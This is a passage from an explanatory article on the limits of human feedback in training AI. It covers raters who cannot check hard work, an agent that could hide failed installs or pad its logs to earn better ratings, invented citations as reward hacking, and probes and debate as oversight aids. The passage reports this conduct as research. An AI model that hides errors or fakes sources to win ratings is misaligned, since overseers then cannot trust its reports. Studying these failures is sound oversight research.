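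The evidence so far favours Hilton on tasks where the facts are available. Restoring the passages reversed one of Wen and colleagues' results, and in the Skywork project most of the gain from human checking came once annotators could look things up and have code run. Neither result covers tasks that are too hard for the checkers. Assistance also carries a risk, because raters who see a model's suggestion tend to adopt it. If the assistant tends to make the same mistakes as the model under review, its help can make raters more confident in a wrong answer.

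### Outputs that raters cannot check

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) distinguishes mistakes caused by haste or inattention, which developers can reduce, from people's inability to judge very difficult work, which it treats as a fundamental limit of the method. Screening and instructions mainly address the first problem. An entrance test can't select people who recognise an error that everyone on the project misses, because the test's gold labels would contain the same error.

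Sometimes a rater has the skill to judge an AI's work but can't see enough of it. For example, an AI agent might install software while the rater reads only its log. If the installation fails, the agent gets a better rating by suppressing the error message. If it succeeds, the agent may get a better rating by wasting time on a long, reassuring log. Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, training on such ratings will produce one or both of these habits. More raters reading the same log would not help. A developer who knows exactly what raters could see can sometimes correct for what they missed, but in other cases several different sets of preferences would explain the same ratings.

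Preference projects often skip checks that are possible but expensive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses invented references as an example. An answer that only looks sourced gets the same rating as one that is sourced unless somebody opens the links. WebGPT's raters did open them, so developers can largely solve the problem for citations by paying raters to check the links or by using software that opens them.

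For harder tasks, researchers have proposed dividing the work into parts that people can judge, having a second model write criticisms or test cases, and having two models debate before a human judge. Habryka had doubts about RLHF but considered debate a real advance, though not a solution to most of the problem. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had seldom tested such aids on the errors that matter here, the subtle ones that mislead people.

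Another option is to look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. An earlier probe had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs almost perfectly, but when Wen and colleagues tried the method on programs from their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* treats such a result as a failure to transfer from one task to another, which leaves open whether the model holds some usable sign of its errors. Developers can't use a probe to replace the checks that raters didn't make until it works on errors that nobody planted.
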